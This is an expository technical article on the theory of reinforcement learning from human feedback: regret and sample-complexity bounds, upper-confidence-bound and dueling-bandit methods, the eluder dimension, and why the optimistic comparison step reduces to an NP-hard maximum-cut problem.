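# Computational cost and theoretical guarantees in learning from human preferences

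## What is an RLHF algorithm asked to do, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a system towards goals that people can recognise but have trouble writing down. For example, most readers can pick the better of two summaries of the same article, though nobody has a formula for a good summary. An RLHF algorithm collects these choices, infers a numerical score (the reward) from them, and adjusts the system until its outputs score higher. The early applications were in simulated robotics and video games. Most people first encountered the method through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now one of several stages of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

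Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so theorists look for algorithms that need few of them. But the algorithms with the strongest guarantees on the number of comparisons often contain a step that no known algorithm performs in reasonable time, while the gradient methods that companies run at scale have weaker guarantees. Tracking the resources each step uses in a single round of the procedure is enough to show where this conflict comes from.

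### One round

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the round in a form common in the theory. In round t, out of T in total:

1. The algorithm selects two policies, π_t and π′_t. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions; for a language model it is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt.
2. Each policy runs once and produces a trajectory, meaning one complete run of states and actions, or one complete response.
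3. A person looks at the two trajectories and says which is better. The answer is a single bit, y_t.
4. The algorithm updates its estimate of the reward from all the answers so far and works out which policies to try next.

In practice, RLHF runs use a handful of very large rounds instead of the thousands of tiny ones in the theorems. For InstructGPT, the model whose method ChatGPT inherited, OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. It then trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model in place of the annotators. For Meta's Llama 2, Lambert counts five RLHF steps.

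### Features, rewards and answers

The theory models how a policy acts in the world as ordinary reinforcement learning does, with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition law that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action alone. In the textbook problem CartPole, the state is the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole hinged to it. The actions are pushing the cart left or right, and the transitions follow the laws of physics. Later rewards usually count for less because the reward at step h is multiplied by γ^h, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

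Many results assume that the reward is linear. A known map φ turns each state and action into d numbers, the features, and the reward is the weighted sum ⟨θ*, φ(s, a)⟩, with a weight vector θ* that the algorithm does not know. For CartPole, one feature might record whether the pole is upright and another how hard the motor works; θ* then expresses how much balance people would give up for a quieter motor. Adding up the discounted features along a trajectory τ gives φ(τ). Averaging φ(τ) over all the trajectories that a policy π might produce gives its feature expectation φ(π), and the value of the policy is

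V_θ(π) = ⟨θ, φ(π)⟩.

However complicated the policy, only d numbers about it matter for its value.

The person's answers enter through the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one trajectory a logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

P(τ preferred to τ′) = σ(⟨θ*, φ(τ) − φ(τ′)⟩), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two trajectories have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the better trajectory has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so no number of comparisons can reveal a constant added to every trajectory's reward. The algorithm doesn't need to learn this constant, because it would not change which policy is best.

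### The language-model version

For a language model, the MDP reduces to a single step. The prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action with one reward, and the response doesn't affect the next prompt. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. Conversations over several turns can make the problem multi-step again. Even the single-step case is difficult because there are so many possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text), there are 10^500 different responses of 100 tokens.

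Training also starts from a capable model, and engineers want to keep what that model already knows. They therefore charge the new policy for moving away from the old one. The result is the KL-regularised objective:

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from π, and π_ref is the reference policy from which preference training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. A larger weight β penalizes this divergence more strongly. Many papers write η = 1/β instead.

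This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, put both terms under one average, and the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. The first term does not depend on π, and the second vanishes exactly when π = π*. So the best policy is the reference policy tilted exponentially towards reward. Suppose the reference policy gives one good response with probability 1%, and that this response has reward 1 while every other response has reward 0. With β = 1 the best policy raises its probability to 2.7%. With β = 0.1 it raises it to 99.6%.

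The formula is hard to use directly because the sum Z(x) runs over every possible response. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes a related difficulty. Even with a linear reward, the tilted policy may have no explicit token-by-token form, and language models generate text one token at a time.

### Regret, sample complexity and coverage

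Regret adds up, over all rounds, how far the policies in use fell short of the best one. In each round Schlaginhaufen and colleagues average the shortfalls of the two policies:

R(T) = Σ_t ½ [(V* − V(π_t)) + (V* − V(π′_t))],

where V* is the value of the best policy and all values use the true θ*. Regret proportional to T means that the algorithm never gets better. Regret that grows like √T means that the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T: a hundred times as many rounds, a tenth of the shortfall.

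Sample complexity is the number of comparisons the algorithm needs before it can output one policy within ε of the best, regardless of how the policies it tried along the way performed. A shortfall of 1/√T corresponds to about 1/ε² comparisons, so halving ε takes four times as many labels. Which measure matters depends on who is affected by the intermediate policies. A company that trains a model in private and releases only the final version can run terrible policies if they are informative, but a service that learns from its own customers cannot.

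Papers define "shortfall" differently. Foster and colleagues measure it as the gap in J_β, which includes the KL penalty. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) contrasts that kind of regret with one that depends only on the top-ranked response. A policy that ranks the right response first but gives it 60% probability, where the optimum gives 99%, has some regret under the KL-penalized measure and none under the top-response measure. The two can shrink at very different speeds, so rates from different papers are comparable only if they bound the same kind of regret.

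The coverage coefficient measures the starting point of training. It is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability the target policy gives a response and the probability the reference policy gives it:

C_cov = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

In the example above, the coefficient is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 100 for β = 0.1. Foster and colleagues describe it informally as the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy before a high reward turns up by chance, and a response with probability 1% does take about 100 draws. If the good response had started with a probability of one in a million, the coefficient at β = 0.1 would exceed 21,000.

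### Labels, trajectories and computation

An RLHF run needs human labels, generated trajectories and computation, and a theorem may bound the amount of one without bounding another.

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at between about $1 and more than $10, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset built by human and AI annotators together, reports that human annotation costs less, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and takes ten seconds to five minutes. At those speeds, 100,000 comparisons take about 280 to 8,300 hours of human work. Although AI labels are cheaper, Lambert observes that companies still regard human data as a substantial technical advantage.

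Each comparison needs two trajectories, but an algorithm can generate many more than it shows to anyone. It might draw a thousand candidate responses and request feedback only on the pair that seems most worth comparing. Foster and colleagues therefore count requests for feedback (T_data) separately from draws from the model (T_comp). They consider data the scarcer of the two in most cases.

The rest of the work is computation: fitting the reward, updating the policy and deciding what to generate. Lambert reports that preference training for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 18 hours for a sweep of learning rates, on 64 GPUs per job. A later reinforcement-learning run used 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, although its rewards came from automatic checks rather than human preferences. Developing the recipe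 can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computation as the last few training runs.

### What "intractable" can mean

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. Doubling n multiplies a running time of n³ by eight, whereas adding one to n doubles a running time of 2^n, so even much faster hardware can handle only slightly larger problems. Size here includes quantities such as the number of features, the length of a response and the accuracy 1/ε. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so a method that checks them all does not run in polynomial time.

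Papers sometimes call a problem "intractable" because it has been proved NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Those problems include many in scheduling, routing and packing for which no one has found a fast algorithm in half a century of trying. Nobody has proved that such algorithms do not exist, but they could exist only if P = NP, which most computer scientists expect to be false. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and the instances that arise in practice may be easier. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object to a standard way of choosing comparisons on the grounds that it requires maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general.

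A weaker claim is that no efficient algorithm is known. XPO, for example, is an exploring method whose training loss is non-convex, so descent can get stuck at a minimum that is not the lowest. Foster and colleagues say it is unknown whether that loss can be minimised in polynomial time, even when there are few possible responses. The question could be settled either way, and they settle part of it by proving hardness for a broad class of such methods.

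Other methods run in polynomial time in theory but are too slow to use. One algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem in every round, which they list among its practical limitations.

Many theorems assume an oracle, a subroutine whose calls the analysis counts instead of its running time. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it makes polynomially many calls and does only polynomial work outside them. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume an oracle that solves ordinary reinforcement learning. Given any reward parameter θ, it returns, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best for that θ. Algorithms that provably do this exist for MDPs with a small finite set of states and for MDPs with a suitable linear structure. For large neural networks, engineers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a gradient method, in place of the oracle.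 PPO performs well, but no general proof shows that it meets the oracle's specification, so the guarantee for the whole algorithm holds only if PPO does meet it. Foster and colleagues assume a more modest oracle, which draws a response from a model, and use the number of draws as a proxy for running time.

### Fitting the reward is the easy part

Of the steps in the round, estimating a linear reward is cheap in every sense just given. Write x_s = φ(τ_s) − φ(τ′_s) for the difference in features between the two trajectories of round s. The natural estimate θ̂_t is the parameter that makes the answers so far most likely, which is to say the one that minimises

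L(θ) = −Σ_s [ y_s log σ(⟨θ, x_s⟩) + (1 − y_s) log σ(−⟨θ, x_s⟩) ]

over all earlier rounds. This is logistic regression, one of the most familiar tools in statistics. The loss is convex: its matrix of second derivatives is a sum of terms σ′(⟨θ, x_s⟩) x_s x_sᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, and none of these terms can bend the surface downwards. There are no false valleys, and standard methods find the bottom quickly. (A reward model in which all the layers of a neural network are in training loses this property. Freeze every layer but the last, and it returns.)

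The estimate comes with an error bar in d dimensions. Let V_t = λI + Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ be the design matrix, a record of which directions past comparisons have tested, with λ a small positive constant. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all rounds at once, the true θ* lies in the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ b_t², with b_t² of order κ[log(1/δ) + d log(t/d)] + λ.

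This ellipsoid is the confidence set, the collection of reward parameters still consistent with the comparisons. Inside it, the error in the estimated reward difference for a pair with feature difference x is at most b_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x). Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and 10,000 comparisons, all between pairs that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The error is then at most b_t/100 for a one-unit difference in the first feature, but the bound for a one-unit difference in the second is still b_t, no better than before any comparisons were collected.

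The constant κ reflects how much harder it is to learn rewards when the only feedback is "better" or "worse". It is the largest value of 1/σ′(z) over all the reward differences z that the model allows. κ is large when these include differences where the logistic curve σ is nearly flat, because a small change in reward there hardly affects the answers. Since 1/σ′(z) = e^z + 2 + e^(−z), κ is never below 4. It is about 150 if differences can reach 5, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. At a difference of 10, people pick the worse trajectory roughly once in 22,000 comparisons, so thousands of answers will look much the same whether the true difference is 10 or 12. The radius b_t contains √κ, which is about 148 when differences can reach 10, and the sample complexity that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove for their own method grows in proportion to κ itself. Long tasks increase κ further,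 because reward differences accumulate over the steps and κ grows exponentially with them.

That figure is a worst case over every pair the model permits, and most pairs in a sensible run will be closer. A finer confidence set, built from the curvature of the loss, removes √κ from the radius, but in existing analyses the factor reappears in the regret bound.

### Choosing what to compare

Fitting the reward is a convex problem, and finding a good policy for a known reward is ordinary reinforcement learning, which theorists assume an oracle can do. The difficulty specific to RLHF is in the first step of the round, where the algorithm chooses the two policies and therefore what people will compare.

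A comparison is worth requesting when x points along a wide axis of the ellipsoid and the answer helps determine which policy is best. The algorithm cannot choose such an x directly. In an MDP it has to find a policy whose trajectories have the right features on average, and in a language model it has to find two suitable responses among 10^500. Passive exploration, which relies on the policy's own randomness, requires no extra computation but may take a long time to produce a good response if coverage is poor. The classical alternative is optimism, which chooses the policy with the highest value under the most favourable reward in the confidence set and therefore requires the hard maximisation.

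Experiments confirm that the choice of pairs matters when labels are few. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several pairing schemes under tight annotation budgets and judged the usual random pairing inefficient. A Swiss-style tournament that pairs items by an approximate measure of information gain clearly outperformed the other schemes. However, it only chooses pairs from the available items and does not address how to find trajectories that no policy has yet produced.

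### What a guarantee covers

All of these guarantees concern the distance to the best policy under θ*, the reward assumed to underlie the comparisons. They don't establish whether θ* captures what people want. In the CartPole experiments of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the task's built-in reward function supplied the "human" answers, so a true reward existed by construction. With real annotators, its existence is an assumption. People disagree, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences and may favour some types of response over others. Some theorists drop the single reward and work with preferences directly.

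Lambert calls the learned reward a proxy at best, and warns of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score after the outputs have stopped improving. Answer length is one example of the gap between score and quality. Average users often prefer longer, more complete-looking answers. An algorithm with zero regret would learn that preference perfectly, and models do become wordier after training on such choices.

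## How do upper-confidence-bound methods choose comparisons, and what do they guarantee?

The simplest setting for upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods is the multi-armed bandit problem, which involves no policies or comparisons. Suppose a newspaper has three headlines for one story and shows each visitor one of them. It wants as many clicks as possible, so it should mostly show the best headline, but it can only learn which is best by showing all three. Each headline is called an arm, a term that comes from slot machines. UCB scores each arm by adding its click rate so far to a bonus that shrinks as more visitors see that headline, then shows the arm with the highest score. A common bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of visitors so far and n is the number who saw that headline.

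Suppose after 1,000 visitors headline A has a click rate of 30% from 620 views, B has 22% from 260 views and C has 10% from 120 views. UCB adds bonuses of 0.149, 0.231 and 0.339 to these rates, giving scores of 0.449, 0.451 and 0.439. It shows B next, although A has the higher click rate. If B is better than its record suggests, the newspaper gains clicks. If not, the extra view lowers B's bonus and UCB soon shows A again.

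With high probability, every headline's true click rate differs from its observed rate by at most its bonus. The best headline's score is then at least its true click rate, and the displayed headline's score is at least as high as the best headline's. The displayed headline's true rate is at most two bonuses below its own score, so it falls short of the best headline's true rate by at most twice the displayed headline's bonus. The proof for RLHF uses the same argument in d dimensions.

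### Dueling bandits

In the dueling bandit problem, an algorithm picks two of K arms each round and learns only which one won, just as a person comparing two outputs reports only which is better. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) adapts UCB to this problem. It assumes that one arm, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the arm with the highest reward. The regret of a round is the Condorcet winner's average advantage over the two chosen arms. If it would beat one of them 60% of the time and the other 70%, the regret is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15.

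For every pair of arms i and j, the algorithm keeps an upper bound on the probability that i beats j, equal to the observed share of wins plus a bonus. It picks a champion from the arms whose upper bound is at least ½ against every rival, since any of these could still be the best. As challenger, it picks the arm with the highest upper bound on the probability of beating the champion. The champion can also be its own challenger, with a probability of exactly ½, so the algorithm compares it with itself only when no rival has an upper bound above ½. Such a comparison gives no information, but it adds no regret if the champion is the best arm. In the long run, the algorithm spends most rounds comparing the best arm with itself.

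Zoghi and colleagues prove that the regret grows only like log t on any fixed problem. They also report an earlier lower bound of order K log T. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) then derives a tight lower bound for very long runs and gives the first algorithm whose regret bound matches it.

These algorithms learn about every pair separately. This is manageable for ten arms, which make 45 pairs, but not for a language model with 10^500 possible responses. A reward that is linear in features avoids this problem because one comparison also gives information about every other pair that differs in the same features.

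### The optimistic rule for policies

The previous section gave an error bar for the estimated reward difference between two trajectories with feature difference x, namely b_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x). Write ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} for the square root, which is the length of x measured so that well-tested directions count for little. Given a policy π′_t to compare against, the optimistic rule chooses

π_t = argmax_π { ⟨θ̂_t, φ(π) − φ(π′_t)⟩ + b_t ‖φ(π) − φ(π′_t)‖_{V_t⁻¹} }.

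The first term is the estimated advantage of π over π′_t, and the second is the exploration bonus. Their sum equals the largest advantage that any reward in the confidence set gives to π, because the maximum of a linear function over an ellipsoid is its value at the centre plus the radius times this weighted length. The rule uses differences from π′_t because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

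In the earlier example with two features, all 10,000 comparisons tested only the first. If the estimated weights are 1 and 0 and b_t = 2, a policy A with 0.5 more of the first feature than π′_t and the same amount of the second has an estimated advantage of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.01. A policy B with 0.2 more of the first feature and 0.3 more of the second has an estimated advantage of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.60. The rule chooses B because its total is 0.80, compared with 0.51 for A. If further comparisons all have B's feature difference and leave the estimate and b_t unchanged, B's bonus falls to 0.31 after 31 of them. Its total is then just below A's, and the rule switches to A.

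### Why the regret grows like √T

Assume that the true reward θ* lies in the confidence set in every round, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let θ̃_t be the reward in the confidence set that gives π_t its optimistic advantage. The rule could have chosen the best policy π*, whose optimistic advantage is at least its true one because θ* is in the set. Therefore

V* − V(π′_t) ≤ ⟨θ̃_t, φ(π_t) − φ(π′_t)⟩.

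In other words, the algorithm over-values the policy it chooses: it credits π_t with at least as large an advantage as the best policy really has. Subtracting the true advantage of π_t from both sides gives

V* − V(π_t) ≤ ⟨θ̃_t − θ*, φ(π_t) − φ(π′_t)⟩ ≤ 2 b_t ‖φ(π_t) − φ(π′_t)‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

The factor 2 appears because θ̃_t and θ* each lie within b_t of the estimate but may lie on opposite sides of it, so the shortfall of π_t is at most twice its bonus.

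The regret also counts the shortfall of π′_t. In their first algorithm, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the previous round's policy as π′_t, so the sum already includes its shortfall. The total regret therefore exceeds the summed shortfalls of π_1, …, π_T by at most a constant.

It remains to add up the bonuses. Let x_t be the feature difference in round t and q_t = x_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ x_t its squared weighted length. The determinant of V_t measures how much the comparisons have revealed in all directions together: for a given radius, the larger the determinant, the smaller the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. Adding the comparison x_t multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + q_t, so every comparison with a large bonus makes the determinant jump. However, the determinant cannot grow without limit. If feature differences have length at most 1, it is at most (λ + T/d)^d after T rounds, and so

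Σ_t log(1 + q_t) ≤ d log(1 + T/(λd)).

With d = 10, λ = 1 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 69. Each round with a weighted length of 0.5 or more adds at least log 1.25 ≈ 0.22 to the left-hand side, so at most 309 of the 10,000 rounds can have a weighted length that large.

Theorists call this the elliptical potential argument. For λ ≥ 1 each q_t is at most 1, which makes it at most 2 log(1 + q_t). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the weighted lengths:

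Σ_t √q_t ≤ √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

In the example, the average weighted length is at most 0.12 over 10,000 rounds and 0.015 over a million. Multiplying the sum of these lengths by 2b_T, where b_T is of order √(κd), gives regret of order d√(κT), up to logarithmic factors.

The bonus uses the average features of each policy, while V_t is built from the trajectories that the policies actually produced. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues relate the two using the fact that the length of an average vector is at most the average length of the vectors. They then use a concentration inequality to show that the sampled lengths stay close to their expectations.

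### Choosing both policies at once

An algorithm can also choose both policies together instead of fixing π′_t in advance. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) proves that treating the pair as one decision, and picking the pair in which π_t beats π′_t most clearly, makes regret grow in proportion to T whenever some policies are better than others. The clearest win pits the best policy against the worst, so the algorithm keeps running bad policies.

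In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) found a rule that works for choosing which policies to compare. In each round, the candidates are the policies whose optimistic advantage over every other policy is at least zero, and the rule selects the pair of candidates with the largest weighted distance ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Here they base V_t on the policies' average features and enlarge the confidence radius to compensate.

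If θ* is in the confidence set, π* is always a candidate. Any other candidate's estimated shortfall against π* is at most the bonus for that pair, and the estimation error adds at most one more bonus. Because the algorithm chooses the most uncertain pair of candidates, the chosen pair's bonus is at least as large as the bonus for any pair that includes π*. Each policy in the chosen pair therefore falls short of π* by at most twice the chosen pair's bonus, and the elliptical potential argument completes the proof.

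Pacchiano and colleagues study an MDP with finitely many states and actions and episodes of H steps. The features can be any known function of the whole trajectory, so the best action can depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode. When the algorithm knows the transition law, the regret is of order κd√T and does not depend on the number of states or actions. The factor is κ rather than √κ because their confidence set is wider than the one above.

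When the transition law is unknown, the bound becomes

κd√T + H^(3/2) √(S A d H T) + H S √(A d H T)

up to logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For d = 10, κ = 150, H = 20, S = 100 and A = 4, the preference term is 1,500√T and the other two add up to about 82,000√T. Learning how the environment behaves would then contribute far more to the bound than learning what people want. A language model avoids that cost, because the next state is always the text so far plus the new token.

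### Preferences that are not linear

The proof so far needs a linear reward, because V_t and its determinant are not defined without one. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, removed this restriction with PbOP (Preference-based Optimistic Planning). PbOP takes a class of functions that predict the probability that one trajectory beats another, and fits one of them to the answers by least squares. Its confidence set contains every function in the class whose predictions on past pairs are close to the fitted function's. The bonus for a new pair is the largest disagreement about that pair between any two functions in the set. PbOP handles uncertainty about the transitions similarly. Then, like the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, it compares the most uncertain pair among the policies that might be optimal.

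To bound the sum of these bonuses, Chen and colleagues use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. Roughly, it counts how often functions that nearly agree on all the earlier pairs can still differ on a new one. Formally, a new pair is ε-independent of the earlier pairs if two functions in the class differ by at least ε on it, even though the square root of their summed squared differences on the earlier pairs is at most ε. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every pair is ε′-independent of the pairs before it.

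For a linear class with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. But it is 999 for a class in which each function assigns 1 to a single item out of 1,000 and 0 to the rest. After seeing 500 items with value 0, we still can't tell which of the other 500 has value 1.

The preference part of the regret bound is

√(d_E · log N · T),

where d_E is the eluder dimension and N is the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely. In the linear case both d_E and log N are of order d, so the bound is again of order d√T. Uncertainty about the transitions adds a similar term with an extra factor √H, which is why the result is often summarised as d√(HT).

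That linear result contains no κ, but it assumes that the probability of winning is linear in the features, which rules out flat stretches where large reward differences barely change that probability. With the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, the bound on the eluder dimension is multiplied by the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and shallowest slopes. This ratio is κ/4, so the regret is of order κd√T, the same as Pacchiano and colleagues obtain.

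Chen and colleagues also measure regret in win probability, which is how far the best policy's chance of beating each policy in use exceeds one half. Pacchiano and colleagues show that this matches regret in reward up to a constant factor when the features and the weight vector have length at most 1. The two measures can differ much more when rewards range more widely. A policy 5 units of reward below the best loses to it more than 99% of the time, so falling another 5 units doubles its regret in reward but hardly changes its regret in win probability.

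Kausik and colleagues extend the approach to people whose reactions depend on a hidden internal state. Someone reading a long answer may become confused or impatient halfway through, and the algorithm sees only the text and the feedback. In one of their examples, any policy that looks only at the current state and the time step stays at least ¼ below the best, which means regret of at least T/4. Their algorithm chooses the most uncertain pair among policies that could be optimal under some model in the confidence set. With feedback at p points in each episode, its regret is of order

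(p S √(HA) + Σ_h √(d_E,h · d_C,h)) √T,

where the sum runs over the feedback points, d_E,h is the eluder dimension of the possible feedback functions at point h and d_C,h is the logarithm of their covering number. Treating the whole history as the state and applying a standard method would instead make the first term exponential in H.

However, the eluder dimension can itself be exponential. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock. With four dials of ten positions each, the eluder dimension at the last dial is at least 9,998. If the lock reacts only to the complete combination, no algorithm can avoid regret of order √(10,000 T), so the large dimension reflects a real difficulty. If each correct dial clicks, a person can solve the lock one dial at a time in at most 40 tries, but the eluder dimension stays as large. Kausik and colleagues therefore define a different dimension,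 which measures how hard each step is once the algorithm has learned the earlier ones. It equals 10 for the clicking lock. Their guarantee based on this dimension covers direct feedback such as clicks, not comparisons.

### What no algorithm can improve

Chen and colleagues prove that every algorithm for learning from trajectory preferences has regret of at least order d√T on some linear problem. Their proof uses a simpler task in which each trajectory receives one bit of feedback, good or bad. A preference algorithm can solve this task if the bits are converted into comparisons. When exactly one of two trajectories is good, it wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides the winner. If the trajectories are good with probabilities p and p′, the first wins with probability (p − p′ + 1)/2, which is linear in the features whenever p and p′ are. A preference algorithm with regret below order d√T would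 therefore achieve similarly low regret on the one-bit task, which Chen and colleagues show is impossible.

The upper bounds therefore have the optimal dependence on d and T, up to logarithmic factors. Reaching an average shortfall of ε takes on the order of d²/ε² comparisons in the worst case, so doubling the number of features quadruples the number of labels. Extra computation cannot reduce this number, because the limit comes from how much information the comparisons provide. This limit is consistent with the log t regret of dueling bandits, which holds for a fixed problem with a fixed gap between the best arm and the others. The √T bounds must also cover problems whose gap is so small, about √(K/T) for K arms, that T rounds are barely enough to detect it.

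It is less clear whether the factors κ and √H are necessary. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that κ is a constant when they call their bound nearly optimal, and neither lower bound establishes how regret must grow with κ. The upper bound of Chen and colleagues exceeds their lower bound by a factor of √H, and they conjecture that a finer analysis would reduce the upper bound.

None of these theorems limits the time the algorithm spends choosing a pair. With K arms, the algorithm only has to scan a table, but the candidate list requires checking every policy against every other. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4^100 ≈ 10^60 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient and attribute this to feedback that depends on whole trajectories, but maximising the bonus is intractable even in small MDPs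 with ordinary step-by-step features. For language models, XPO avoids an explicit search over policies by building the optimism into a training loss.

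## Why does the upper-confidence-bound step become intractable?

Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses optimism, but there the optimistic step takes little computation. The learner sees a reward after every action, so it can keep a separate record for each state and action. It adds a bonus of order H/√n(s, a) to the reward for taking action a in state s, where n(s, a) is the number of times it has tried that action in that state and H is the number of steps in an episode. It then looks for the policy with the highest total of rewards and bonuses.

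Dynamic programming finds this policy by working backwards. At the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest reward plus bonus. At each earlier step, the learner adds the already computed expected total from the next state and again keeps the best action. With S states, A actions and H steps, this takes about S²AH operations. For 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 800,000 operations, although there are 4^2000 ≈ 10^1204 ways to assign an action to every state and step. The method can avoid comparing whole policies because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the learner got there.

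The bonus from the previous section, b_t ‖φ(π) − φ(π′_t)‖_{V_t⁻¹}, breaks this rule because it is the length of a sum. Suppose the first half of an episode contributes +3 or −3 in some untested direction, and the second half can add +1 or −1. After +3, adding +1 gives a length of 4 and adding −1 gives 2. After −3, adding −1 gives 4 and adding +1 gives 2. The best continuation therefore depends on the first half, even if both histories lead to the same state. The learner could include the accumulated features in the state, but if each of d features can take m values, that multiplies the number of states by m^d.

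Replacing the length of the sum with the sum of the lengths at each step makes dynamic programming work again, but the regret bound fails. The sum of the lengths is never smaller, so the rule stays optimistic. But suppose policy A always gains one unit of some feature at one step and loses it at the next, and no other comparison tests that feature. The two contributions cancel, so comparing A's trajectories gives no information about the feature's weight, and A's step-by-step bonus never shrinks. The learner can keep choosing A indefinitely, even over a policy that the data already show is better.

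### A convex function over occupancy measures

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, identified the problem in a setting where the learner sees only the sum of its rewards for each episode. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a table of the expected number of visits to each state and action. The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward, so it is linear in the table. The feature expectation φ(π) is also linear in the table.

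The tables that policies can produce form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, because expected arrivals in a state must match expected departures. The polytope's corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and dynamic programming finds that corner.

The bonus is convex because it is a norm of a linear function of the table. By the triangle inequality, its value halfway between two tables is at most the average of its values at those tables. Adding the linear estimate of the reward preserves convexity. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues make the same argument for comparisons, where subtracting the fixed vector φ(π′_t) does not affect convexity.

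Convex functions such as the logistic loss are easy to minimise but can be hard to maximise. The maximum lies at a corner of the feasible set, but many corners can be higher than all their neighbours without being the highest, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### A chain of binary choices

Suppose an episode has H steps, and at step h the learner picks a_h = +1 or −1. The state is the step number. Feature h records the choice a_h, so φ(τ) = (a_1, …, a_H) and d = H. Suppose also that the comparison policy π′_t picks +1 or −1 with equal probability at every step, so φ(π′_t) = 0.

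To maximise the estimated reward Σ_h θ̂_h a_h, the learner evaluates two options at each step and keeps the better one. That takes about 2H operations, or 100 for a chain of 50 steps. Now write M for V_t⁻¹ and look at the squared length in the bonus:

aᵀMa = Σ_i M_ii + 2 Σ_{i<j} M_ij a_i a_j.

The first sum is the same for every trajectory because a_i² = 1. Each term in the second sum depends on the choices at two steps. If M_ij is positive, the term is larger when steps i and j have the same sign, and if M_ij is negative, it is larger when they have opposite signs. It may be impossible to maximise every term at once. For example, if M_ij is negative for every pair among three steps, at least two of those steps must still share a sign. In general the learner has to choose among 2^H sign patterns, about 10^15 for 50 steps.

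This problem contains maximum cut, a classic NP-hard problem. Given a graph, the task is to divide its vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let each step of the chain be a vertex, and let M be the graph Laplacian L, which has the number of edges at each vertex on its diagonal, −1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge, and 0 elsewhere. Then

aᵀLa = Σ_{edges (i, j)} (a_i − a_j)²,

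which is four times the number of edges whose ends have opposite signs. The trajectory with the largest bonus is therefore a maximum cut. (L has no inverse, so it cannot equal V_t⁻¹ exactly, but L + εI can, up to scale, and the extra term adds the same εH to every squared length.)

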